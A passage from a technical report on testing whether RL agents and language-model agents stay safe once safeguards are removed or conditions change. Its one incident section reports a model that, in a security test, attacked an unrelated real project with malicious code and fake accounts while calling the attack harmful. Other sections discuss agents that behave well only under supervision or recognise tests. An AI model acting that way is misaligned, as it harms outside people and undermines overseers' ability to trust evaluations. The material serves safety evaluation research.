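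The same small penalty was enough in three-dimensional docking, where penalised agents succeeded in 89% of runs with the shield and 92% without it. On the pendulum task, PPO agents trained with the shield kept the pendulum within its limits in every run, with or without the shield and whether or not they had been penalised for interventions. But this held only when the training records contained the agents' own proposed actions. Agents whose records contained the shield's corrected actions instead became dependent on the shield. When it was switched off, their average return fell from 851 to 307 out of a possible 1,000, and their average run ended after 65 of its 200 steps.

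### What a success rate can hide

An agent can complete its task while breaking the safety rule for most of a run. Hamilton and colleagues also trained docking agents with a shield that looks up a safe set computed in advance. Agents trained without penalties for the shield's interventions succeeded in 85% of runs with the shield and 83% without it. Without the shield, however, they exceeded the speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, braking only near the end. Agents trained with penalties exceeded it on about one step per run, but an evaluator who compared only success rates would have concluded that neither group depended on the shield.

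Averages can also hide rare failures. One group of pendulum agents was trained with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and a shield without penalties. With the shield on, all 1,000 runs lasted the full 200 steps. With it off, the average length was 199.807 steps and the standard deviation was 6.1. These figures fit a single run that failed after 7 steps while the other 999 lasted to the end. The average return barely changed, but for a machine that must never fail, that run matters more than the average.

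Pooling results from several agents can also hide differences between them. A success rate of 34% could mean that three or four of the ten agents nearly always docked and the rest nearly always failed, or that each agent docked about a third of the time. Hamilton and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of results that only some of the agents became dependent on the safeguard. But any set of yes-or-no outcomes with that average has the reported spread of 0.47, so distinguishing the two cases requires separate results for each agent. Averages over seeds help designers choose a training method, but they still need to test the particular agent they intend to deploy.

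Counting the shield's interventions is an easier way to estimate how much an agent depends on it, because this requires no unprotected runs. In a simulated three-dimensional quadrotor, Haroon and colleagues found that the shield never intervened, even after they changed the machine's mass by 30% or disturbed its thrust. They describe this as a property of the policy in the tested conditions and do not guarantee it outside them. The count can be misleading even in familiar conditions. In three-dimensional docking with penalties, Hamilton and colleagues' shield intervened about once in 1,000 runs, yet the same agents averaged 1.2 violations per run with the shield off. The two figures should have been close if the shield and the violation count had used the same criterion, so violations should be counted separately.

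### Agents that trained with action masks

An action mask hides what the policy would do without it even more completely than a shield does, because the agent never proposes a blocked action. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and descends through a dungeon. The game has 43 actions, but usually only five to eight are valid. The mask removes actions that cannot work, such as descending where there is no ladder, and dangerous ones, such as walking into lava.

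Agents that trained with masks reached an average return of 45.6 with the true masks and −0.9 without them. Each lost point of health lowers the return by 0.1, so an agent that loses nine points and achieves nothing scores −0.9. Agents with two other network designs that trained with masks also fell to −0.9 without them.

Zabounidis and colleagues list the −0.9 among results for predicted masks, but the masked-only agents had no component for predicting masks, and they do not specify what these agents received in place of the true ones. If the agents ran with no mask, the collapse measures how much they depended on masks. If an untrained predictor supplied an arbitrary mask, that mask may have blocked the actions they needed. The figure therefore cannot be read simply as the effect of removing the mask.

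The probabilities the policy assigns to actions before masking are better evidence. In states where descending was impossible, the masked agents' networks still gave it a probability of roughly 30% to 50%. Training never corrects the scores of masked actions, so it does little to make the network represent these states differently from the ones where descending works. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's internal activations in the two kinds of state and found a correlation of about 0.8.

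The proposed remedy is to train the network to predict whether each action is valid. The simulator supplies the right answers during training, and the predictions replace the true mask at deployment. Agents with this extra training scored 48.8 with the true masks and 43.2 with predicted ones, the latter close to the 43.9 of agents that had never used masks. The correlation fell to about 0.4.

The predictor was about 99% accurate for each action, which over 43 actions still means an error in roughly two states in five. It mattered a great deal which actions it got right. The successful version gave more weight in training to errors that would change what the agent did, and a version without this weighting scored only 21.2 with predicted masks. Even the successful version replaces the original safeguard with a learned one, which may fail in the same novel states as the policy.

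### How training can suppress an action before it is needed

Training without the mask does not avoid all of these problems. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that when an agent trains this way, learning to avoid an action in familiar states can also make the agent less likely to choose that action in an unvisited state where it is needed.

In one example, an agent must walk right along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend", an action that has no use anywhere else. While the agent is still learning to walk along the corridor, every update favours "right" and lowers the score of "descend". The network uses the same parameters for every state, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. By the time the agent gets there, it almost never tries to descend.

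In the theorem, the policy gives action a the score φ(s)·w_a in state s, where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action. A higher score means a higher probability. Let s* be the unvisited state in which the action is valid. A training update lowers the action's score in s* by

κ = η φ(s*) · E[π(a|s) |A(s,a)| φ(s)].

Here η is the step size, E is the average over visited states, π(a|s) is the action's current probability, and |A(s,a)| is how much worse the action is than the policy's average choice. If K is the sum of these reductions over all updates so far and n is the number of actions, then

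π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n.

The proof assumes that all n actions start with equal probability in s*, that the suppressed action is worse than the best valid action in every visited state, and that the description of s* overlaps enough with those of visited states to make κ positive. The changes in score across the n actions in s* always add up to zero, so the sum of the exponentials of the scores, which the policy uses to compute probabilities, cannot drop below its starting value. The suppressed action's own exponential has shrunk to e^(−K) times its starting value, so its probability is at most e^(−K)/n.

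With 43 actions, the starting probability is about 2.3%. If the reductions add up to K = 5, the bound is about 0.016%. In Craftax, the measured probability of descending when that action was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames of unmasked training, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. Agents eventually reached ladders often enough to relearn the action, which explains how they still finished with a return of 43.9.

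The decay is exponential in K, but not necessarily in training time. Each reduction is proportional to the action's current probability in visited states, so the reductions shrink as the action becomes rare there. Designers can also reward the policy for keeping its choices varied, which gives the probability a floor of

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))),

where r_max is the largest reward, β is the weight of the variety bonus and γ is the discount factor. In the main Craftax experiments β was 0.002 and γ was 0.999. Even if the largest reward were only 1, the floor would be e^(−500,000), which is zero for practical purposes.

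The same thing could happen to emergency actions, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. An emergency stop makes the delivery robot late and is worse than driving on in almost every ordinary state. If training contains no real emergencies, updates would make the policy less likely to stop everywhere, including in novel states that resemble ordinary ones. The algebra would apply if stopping were worse than the best alternative in every visited state, but Zabounidis and colleagues measured only actions such as descending and opening doors. An evaluator can check for this by staging emergencies in a simulator with the safeguard off and recording how likely the policy is to stop.

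### A danger zone that agents avoided without a safeguard

Some agents keep following a safety rule after the safeguard is switched off. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move a point across a flat area to a given goal. In the middle of the area was a circular danger zone of radius 0.4, with a more hazardous core of radius 0.2. Starts and goals were always outside the zone, but the direct route between them often crossed it.

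Their agent learns to estimate the probability that each action will lead to the goal, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from each of its own runs both as a successful example of reaching the places it actually went and as evidence about the goal it was meant to reach. A run that ends far from that goal lowers the estimates for the actions in it.

To teach the safety rule, Zhang and colleagues set the target probability of any unsafe action to zero, whatever the goal. Without this change, a run that cut through the zone and reached the goal would have counted as a success. They tested the zero targets alone and with each of two safeguards. One replaced an unsafe action with the best safe alternative, and the other blocked it and left the agent where it was. They also tested each safeguard without the zero targets, which made five settings.

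At test time they disabled every intervention and ran 5,000 trajectories for each method and setting, across five seeds. In almost all settings, their agents reached the goals accurately and kept out of the core. Agents that learned from rewards and penalties for danger did less well. Some still entered the core, and others avoided it only because they stayed far from their goals.

Setting the target to zero labels the unsafe action itself as a failure for every goal, which the training records that made other agents dependent on the safeguard did not do. No goal then makes the action worthwhile, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

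However, two of the five settings had no zero targets, and since almost all five worked, at least one of those two probably worked too. Ordinary learning from failed runs may have contributed. For example, if a safeguard kept stopping the agent at the edge of the zone, the agent would miss its goal and lower its estimate for heading that way. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn such a rule, but not that zero targets are necessary.

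The danger zone was also in the same place in training and testing, so the agents had to remember a familiar hazard rather than recognise a new one. A policy can pass this kind of test and still fail with unfamiliar patients or tasks. Further training can also undo what an agent has learned. In the video game Pong, for example, agents trained with penalties returned to behaviour they had learned to avoid.

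### Withdrawing supervision as a distribution shift

Hamilton and colleagues' docking agents observed only positions and velocities, so they could not detect whether the shield was on. When they sped without it, they were following the same policy as before. Haroon and colleagues' agents, however, receive a signal that shows whether the shield acted at the previous step, and an agent that works from written instructions may read that a person will review its work. Agents with such information could learn to behave differently when supervised, as in Leike and colleagues' environment, where the highest-scoring policy takes a forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor is away.

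Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, treats the move from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift. Researchers often call an agent aligned if its true goal matches the one its designers intended. Plaut objects that nobody can observe this goal directly and that it may not even be a coherent concept. An agent with the wrong goal may behave well because it has no opportunity to misbehave, or because it is pretending while people watch. Plaut therefore starts from behaviour. An agent that acts as intended is aligned in that situation, and the remaining question is whether it will also do so in other situations, including those without supervision.

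This framing makes the problem testable, since an evaluator can remove the supervision and observe what changes. But it reveals little about why an agent failed, and an agent that tries to be safe and makes a mistake needs a different remedy from one that does not try. Plaut accepts that this difference matters and presents the behavioural view as a complement to discussion of goals. Plaut also notes that some failures in deployment were already present in training but too rare for anyone to notice, so they do not come from a shift. The single failed pendulum run shows how easily that can happen.

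The test is less reliable when the agent can recognise it. An agent that behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation will pass with the safeguard on or off, and D will be zero. Evaluators can remove the obvious cues, but they cannot always reproduce the opportunities the agent will have in deployment. Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, divides an AI system's possible inputs into safe ones, which people can use for training and testing, and dangerous ones, on which the system could escape human control if it tried. People cannot safely test behaviour on dangerous inputs, because one failure might be irreversible. They have to rely on good behaviour carrying over from the safe inputs, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

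This is manageable for the delivery robot, because its designers can pad the stairs or build a copy in a simulator. It is harder for a system whose dangerous options include breaking out of the simulator. Carlsmith adds that more capable systems have dangerous options in more situations, so fewer inputs remain safe to test. Each new set of dangerous inputs is a new first attempt, though success on an earlier set is evidence that the approach works.

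Carlsmith also gives reasons to think the step may be manageable. People trust close friends not to kill them without having tested it, and engineers landed on the Moon without being able to practise the landing itself. The system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every imaginable one. Researchers can also test an AI system in far more situations than they could test a person, and they can study similar transitions where failure is harmless. For example, they could give an agent new permissions in a sealed copy of a company's network and check whether its behaviour changes.

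The argument is strongest for agents that are not trying to deceive their evaluators. Such an agent has no reason to treat the harmless transitions differently from the dangerous one, so each harmless transition is evidence about the dangerous one. A deceptive agent could behave well in every test it recognised, so a long record of passed tests would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in deployment. Carlsmith therefore treats preventing such deception as a separate step, and expects the rest of the problem to be much easier once that step has succeeded.

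A similar objection applies to Plaut's proposal that agents ask for help when they are uncertain, since a misaligned agent could choose not to ask. Plaut concedes this and replies that the method is meant for training, where it should produce an agent that is uncertain about its own objective and therefore has a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch misaligned agents afterwards. This is a reasonable answer for someone designing an agent, but it does not help someone who must judge a finished one without knowing whether the training worked.

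## Testing safety under conditions absent from training

An agent that stays safe without its safeguard has passed a test in familiar conditions. To find out whether its safety carries over to unfamiliar ones, an evaluator again freezes the policy but now changes the patients, tasks or surroundings. The *safety generalisation gap* is

G = S_training − S_new,

where S is a safety score for which higher is better. The safeguard must be on for both scores or off for both, since otherwise G would also include the policy's dependence on it.

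### Diabetes treatment for unfamiliar patients

Kwon and colleagues measured this gap in simulated diabetes treatment. Their agent recommends insulin doses and meals. It observes glucose readings, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body, but not the traits that make patients respond differently, such as how strongly insulin lowers their glucose.

The researchers used eight algorithms that limit expected cost during training. They divided the patients into nine groups, by age and by type of diabetes and treatment, and trained a separate policy for each group on a single patient. They then ran each policy, without a shield, on nine other patients. The test episodes lasted seven days, compared with one day in training.

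The main measure is the share of time that glucose stays in the healthy range, from 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. A second measure, the risk index, increases as glucose moves away from healthy values in either direction. For a single reading g it is

r = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381)]².

Both ends of the healthy glucose range score about 7.7 on the index. The index rises faster below the range than above it because low glucose is more dangerous in the short term. A reading 16 below the range (54) scores about the same as one 52 above it (232).

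| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
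| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The safety requirements were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven of the algorithms met both requirements on average for the training patient but neither for the unseen patients. For CPO, the time outside the healthy range rose from about 3.1 to 5.6 hours a day.

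PCPO has no gap between training and unseen patients, but only because its policies were already unsafe on the patients they trained on. A small gap is reassuring only if the training score was good. The other seven algorithms' training scores span 6.6 points, but their scores on unseen patients span only 3.6, so picking the one with the best training score would have gained little for new patients.

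### What determines the size of the gap

An agent that has treated only one patient cannot tell which of that patient's reactions are typical. Kwon and colleagues limited training to one patient because data on individual patients are often scarce. This makes the test severe, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much the gap would shrink with more training patients. The figure of roughly ten points is therefore a poor guide to agents trained on many patients.

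The longer episodes also complicate the comparison. Time in range is a percentage, so extra days do not lower it by themselves. It falls only if control gets worse, for example because small dosing errors build up until the policy reaches states that never occurred in a one-day episode. The published comparison combines this effect with the effect of the new patients. Separating them would take two more tests, one with the training patient for seven days and one with the unseen patients for a single day. If CPO scored 82% on its training patient over seven days, about half of its gap would come from the length of the episode.

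The training patient may also have been easier to treat than the others. An evaluator could check this by training a separate policy on each of the other patients and testing it on the patient it was trained on. PCPO did slightly better on the unseen patients, but this is only weak evidence that they were not harder, because its policies were so poor.

Random variation between training runs is a less likely explanation, because FOCOPS's score fell by 12.7 points, while its scores varied between runs by less than half a point.

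Averaging over patients can hide differences between them, just as pooling the docking agents' results could. CPO's mean time in range would still be 76.7% if eight patients spent 80% of the time in range and the ninth only 50%. An evaluator should therefore report the worst result as well as the mean.

### Why safety may carry over less well than skill

For an agent that treats diabetes, keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety requirement. Many other agents can complete a task unsafely, so their skill could carry over to a new task even if their safety did not. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this happens partly because of the nature of safe behaviour, and that better training methods alone may not prevent it.

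Suppose two desks stand a metre apart on the far side of an open stairwell. A delivery robot that ignores the stairs sets off in almost the same direction for both. A careful robot might pass the stairwell on the left to reach one desk and on the right to reach the other. Learning the safe route to the first desk would then be little help in reaching the second.

The *Lipschitz constant* measures how abruptly the correct behaviour can change from one task to another. If f(V) is the correct behaviour for task V, then

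Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖

over all pairs of different tasks, where ‖·‖ measures the size of a difference. The constant L that limited how fast a robot's safety margin could fall with distance is the same idea applied to places instead of tasks. When the constant is large, a learner needs more closely spaced training tasks. If behaviour changes 3.3 times as fast and the learner relies on the nearest task it knows, the tasks must be 3.3 times as close together to keep the worst error the same. For destinations on a floor plan, that means about 11 times as many.

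Slutzky and colleagues proved their result for a simple class of machines whose state x changes according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t,

where u is the command, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu. The matrix Q defines the task by specifying how much each deviation of the state from zero matters, and R is the fixed price of using commands. In both cases the best command is a matrix K(Q) multiplied by the state. K_unsafe(Q) maximises the average reward under random disturbances, while K_safe(Q) maximises the reward under the worst disturbance of a limited total size. The theorem states that

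Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe).

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the machine's own dynamics can multiply the size of a state in one step, and ‖B‖ is the corresponding factor for commands. ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some commands carry only a small penalty. The alignment factor α is at most 1, and equals 1 when the slowest natural decay, the strongest effect of commands and the smallest penalty all occur in the same direction of the state. The proof also requires ‖A‖ to be well below 1 and the matrices to share a set of such directions.

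If ‖B‖, ‖R⁻¹‖ and α all equal 1, the coefficient is 1/(6‖A‖). When ‖A‖ is 0.05, the coefficient is 3.3, so the safe behaviour must change at least 3.3 times as abruptly as the unsafe behaviour. The coefficient falls to 1 when ‖A‖ is 1/6, and above that the theorem no longer shows that the safe behaviour must change more abruptly. When ‖A‖ is 0.2, for example, the coefficient is 0.83, which allows the safe behaviour to change more smoothly than the unsafe behaviour.

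These values correspond to unusual machines. With ‖A‖ = 0.05 and no commands or disturbances, any state shrinks to at most 5% of its size in one step. A robot that stays where it is when it receives no command has ‖A‖ of at least 1, which the theorem does not cover.

Slutzky and colleagues therefore also estimated both constants numerically for 90 randomly generated systems that did not have to meet the theorem's conditions. The safe constant was consistently larger. But ‖A‖ was at most 0.7 in these systems, so evidence for machines with lasting momentum or position has to come from other experiments.

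### Learning from safe and unsafe teachers

In two such experiments by Slutzky and colleagues, some students learned to imitate a safe teacher, while others learned from a teacher that performed the same tasks but ignored safety.

The first experiment used a simulated quadcopter that flies to a target. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and then faced ten new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and the other had practised against the worst pushes an adversary could find. In the second experiment, a small language model entered customer records in a simulated web browser. It learned from 24 kinds of task and then faced six new ones. Its safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data and flagging phone numbers that do not have ten digits.

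| Student | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Language model | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

For the language model, the error is the percentage of actions that differ from the teacher's. For the quadcopter, it is the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's commands, relative to the size of the teacher's command and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 144.7 corresponds to a typical difference of about 12% of the command, and 24.8 to about 5%.

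In both settings, the students matched the two kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks, but the students of safe teachers did much worse on new ones. This supports the argument, but neither figure measures harm. A quadcopter whose commands are off by 12% may still avoid every cube, while one with a much smaller error may hit one. The evaluation also used states the teacher had reached, so it doesn't show how a student behaves after its errors take it elsewhere. The cubes stayed in the same places throughout, so the students faced new destinations but no new hazards.

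The language model's score is also weak because an action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's exactly. A student that gave the right warning in different words was marked wrong. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions over its 270 runs and the unsafe one took 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were additional, and presumably most of these were warnings. Differences in wording could account for much of the nine-point difference on unseen tasks even if the student never missed a warning. The benchmark includes programs that check whether an agent has kept the rules, and their results for the students would be more informative.

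The student model had only one billion parameters, very few by current standards, and had to infer the safety rules from the teacher's actions because it never saw them. A company would normally put such rules in the agent's instructions, where a more capable model could apply them to an unfamiliar form. The study also covers only imitation. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator experiences the results of its mistakes, but a student copying a careful teacher rarely does.

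Slutzky and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assess safety on new tasks separately from success on those tasks and from safety on familiar ones, and their experiments justify this. They also suggest that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, but this is harder to judge because neither the quadcopter nor the language-model experiment varied the number of training tasks. A larger Lipschitz constant implies that an agent needs more examples, but more examples could still be enough.

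### When skill carries over and the goal does not

A skilled agent can also be unsafe because of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which it remains competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

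The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin. However, "collect the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same actions in every training level, so training did not favour either. The delivery robot that learned to drive to blue lamps has the same problem.

The diabetes policies failed differently, because they became worse at pursuing their only goal. An evaluator can distinguish the two kinds of failure by scoring more than one goal. When the robot reaches the right desk less often, it has lost skill if it also reaches fewer lamps, but if it reaches lamps as reliably as before, it has kept its skill and is pursuing the wrong goal. The evaluator has to guess which cues the agent might be following, so any cue that nobody thought of will go untested.

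Testing is more complicated with language models because an evaluator can also ask the model what it ought to do, and the model may answer correctly but act wrongly.

### A model that attacked after calling the attack harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5, a language model from Anthropic, could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model instead attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The model had internet access during the test, and its usual cyber safeguards were off.

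Researchers at the institute then investigated whether the model had misunderstood its situation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took a summary of the model's earlier work, of the kind agents use to keep track of long tasks, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue the task, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. Separately, they gave it the same edited summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

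After about four such edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The added evidence changed the model's answers but not its actions, so a simple misunderstanding does not explain this pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest two contributing causes. One is a form of motivated reasoning. The model often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was simulated, and its clearly invalid arguments all favoured that conclusion, which let it continue with its approach. The other is that its safety training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They present this as a hypothesis because they lacked the information about the model's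 training needed to test it.

The second explanation resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the model kept its skill but stopped respecting limits. But the evidence does not yet show that the model had a stable goal of its own. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about real harm. In the other runs, the model may not have considered it.

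Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they also answered that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models gave answers that clearly conflicted with their actions.

A questionnaire cannot replace a test of behaviour, because a model that correctly explains why an action is forbidden may still take that action thirty steps into a hard task. Evaluators therefore have to run long tasks to learn how an agent behaves during them.

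Järviniemi and colleagues did this on a larger scale, with 100 simulated security challenges and eight models. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where the obstacles are smaller. Anthropic's later models attempted it in at most 1% of runs and usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. However, these models also suspected much more often that they were taking a safety test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from safer behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

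### What trials without failure can prove

The incident also shows how easily a short test can miss a dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%. At that rate, ten runs would have about a one-in-ten chance of including no such actions. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122 across all the models. If the two counts use the same criterion, the other models took unsanctioned actions in 1 of their 79 runs. At that rate, a test of fifty runs would miss the behaviour more than half the time.

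The earlier figure of 300 clean runs for a 1% limit is one case of a general formula. If an agent fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. Thirty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

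The hardest part of applying this rule is deciding what counts as one trial. Suppose a diabetes policy had kept all nine unseen patients safe. Each patient supplies a week of readings, and repeating every week a hundred times with different meals would give precise estimates for those nine people but would hardly help predict the policy's safety for a tenth. To estimate the share of patients the policy would fail, n is therefore 9, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 28%. For the six unseen kinds of task in the customer-records experiment, the bound would be 39% even if the agent had handled all of them perfectly. Testing more conditions is therefore usually more useful than repeating the same ones.

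The rule also applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose that the delivery robot completes 3,000 clean runs, which puts its failure rate below 0.1%, but that none of them included a wet ramp. If 2% of the hospital's deliveries cross one, the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.98 × 0.1% + 2% ≈ 2.1%,

about twenty times the figure from the test. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the condition that was missing, and further runs on dry floors would not reduce it. An evaluator can reduce it by estimating how often each condition will occur in deployment and drawing the test conditions in those proportions. That works only for conditions someone has listed.

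When designers find a failure, they usually adjust the agent and test it again. If they reuse the same patients or buildings, they fit the agent to the test, and a test without failures no longer supports the 3/n bound. Kwon and colleagues warn of this danger for their own benchmark. Designers can avoid it by holding back some conditions and testing only the final version on them.

### Searching for dangerous conditions

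Random trials are inefficient at finding rare failures. Suppose the robot tips over only when it turns on a steep ramp with a heavy load, and that this combination makes up 1 in 2,000 of the test conditions. An evaluator who draws 300 conditions at random has an 86% chance of missing the failure.

A search for failures can use near misses to find them sooner. For example, the evaluator records how close a robot came to tipping in each run, takes the run with the smallest margin, and varies its slope, load and speed. Repeating this step moves the tests towards conditions in which the robot fails. The method works well when the margin shrinks gradually, but is less useful for failures that come without warning, such as a sensor that stops working at a particular temperature.

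In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) search where the evidence about safety is weakest. They run the policy many times and label each run safe or unsafe. From these labels they draw two boundaries around the states in which the policy appears safe. The stricter boundary tolerates a lower probability of violating the safety rules than the looser one. States between the two boundaries, which meet only the looser standard, are "tentatively unsafe".

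To turn this region into test scenarios, Prashant and Easwaran train a neural network to compress each state the agent has met into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct states from such lists. Lists chosen from between the two boundaries produce new uncertain states. The agent then practises from these states, which narrows the gap between the boundaries. They report that random disturbances and random exploratory actions were much less effective at narrowing it. An evaluator could use the same states purely as tests.

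Their guarantee assumes that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment, which a novel state violates. The scenario generator has a related limit because it was trained on states the agent had already encountered. It can combine familiar features in unusual ways but is unlikely to generate a ramp if the building had none. People who know the hospital have to add such conditions.

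A failure found by a search is a real failure of the agent, at least in the simulator. But the share of searched scenarios in which the agent fails does not estimate how often it will fail in use, because the search favours dangerous conditions. The 60% rate for Mythos 5 has the same limitation, because Järviniemi and colleagues designed the scenarios around the incident and began each one with a record of failed attempts at the challenge. If a search finds no failures, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the scenarios were not a random sample.

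An evaluator needs to keep two sets of results. A search for failures provides a list of known failures, which designers can repair and retest after every change to the agent. A separate set of random trials, drawn to resemble deployment and not used to guide repairs, provides a bound on the failure rate.

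## Training for a wider range of conditions

When designers find a dangerous condition in testing, such as a wet ramp, they can add it to the training. They can also vary the training conditions from the start, so that the agent meets fewer new states in deployment.

### Randomising the simulator

*Domain randomisation* trains an agent in many versions of a simulator. Before each episode, the training program draws new values for settings such as floor friction, load, lighting and furniture layout. The policy can't rely on any single value, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range. Developers hope the real building will then look like one more variation.

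A survey, *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), traces the visual version of the method to 2017, when an object detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. That year, researchers also flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained in randomised simulations. Later projects also randomised the dynamics and trained a robot hand to turn objects and then to handle a Rubik's Cube. For the cube, the training program widened the randomisation ranges as the policy improved. Designers who have data from the real machine can instead adjust the ranges until simulated runs match real ones.

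### The best average policy and the best worst-case policy

Randomised training usually maximises the average reward over all the simulators, so a rare dangerous condition has little influence on the policy. Robust training judges each policy by its worst result in a set U of possible environments:

maximise min J_R(π, P) subject to max J_C(π, P) ≤ d.

Here P is one environment's transition probabilities, and both the minimum and the maximum are over every P in U. As before, J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost and d is the cost limit.

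Suppose that the delivery robot's simulator has a dry floor in 90% of episodes and a wet one in 10%, and that the limit is 0.5 near misses per run. The designers compare three driving speeds:

| Speed | Reward, dry | Reward, wet | Average reward | Near misses, dry | Near misses, wet | Average near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 10 | 37 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Moderate | 32 | 30 | 31.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
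| Slow | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Training on the average selects the fast policy, which has the highest average reward and stays within the near-miss limit on average, but causes six times the permitted number of near misses on wet floors. The robust objective rules out the fast policy and selects the moderate speed, whose worst reward is 30. Its average reward is 5.2 points lower than the fast policy's.

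The fast policy's average also depends on a guess about how often floors are wet. In a hospital where 20% of runs cross a wet floor, it would average 0.68 near misses and exceed the limit. The moderate policy stays within the limit whatever the proportion, but its safety depends on the list of conditions being complete.

A longer list can make the robot too cautious. If the designers add an icy loading bay where the moderate speed causes two near misses and the slow speed causes 0.4, only the slow speed remains within the limit. The robot then loses 12 points on every dry floor because of a place it may never visit. If they add an even more slippery surface, the robot might have to stay at its charging station.

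### Training against an adversary

A realistic set U contains far too many environments to check one by one. Adversarial training searches for bad cases automatically, by letting a second learned policy interfere with the agent. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, blend the two policies' commands:

performed action = (1 − α) × agent's action + α × adversary's action.

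The adversary learns to maximise cost, and α sets its strength. Random noise was also tried in place of the adversary. The reasoning is that a heavier load or a slippery floor changes how a machine responds to a command, much as if the command itself had been altered.

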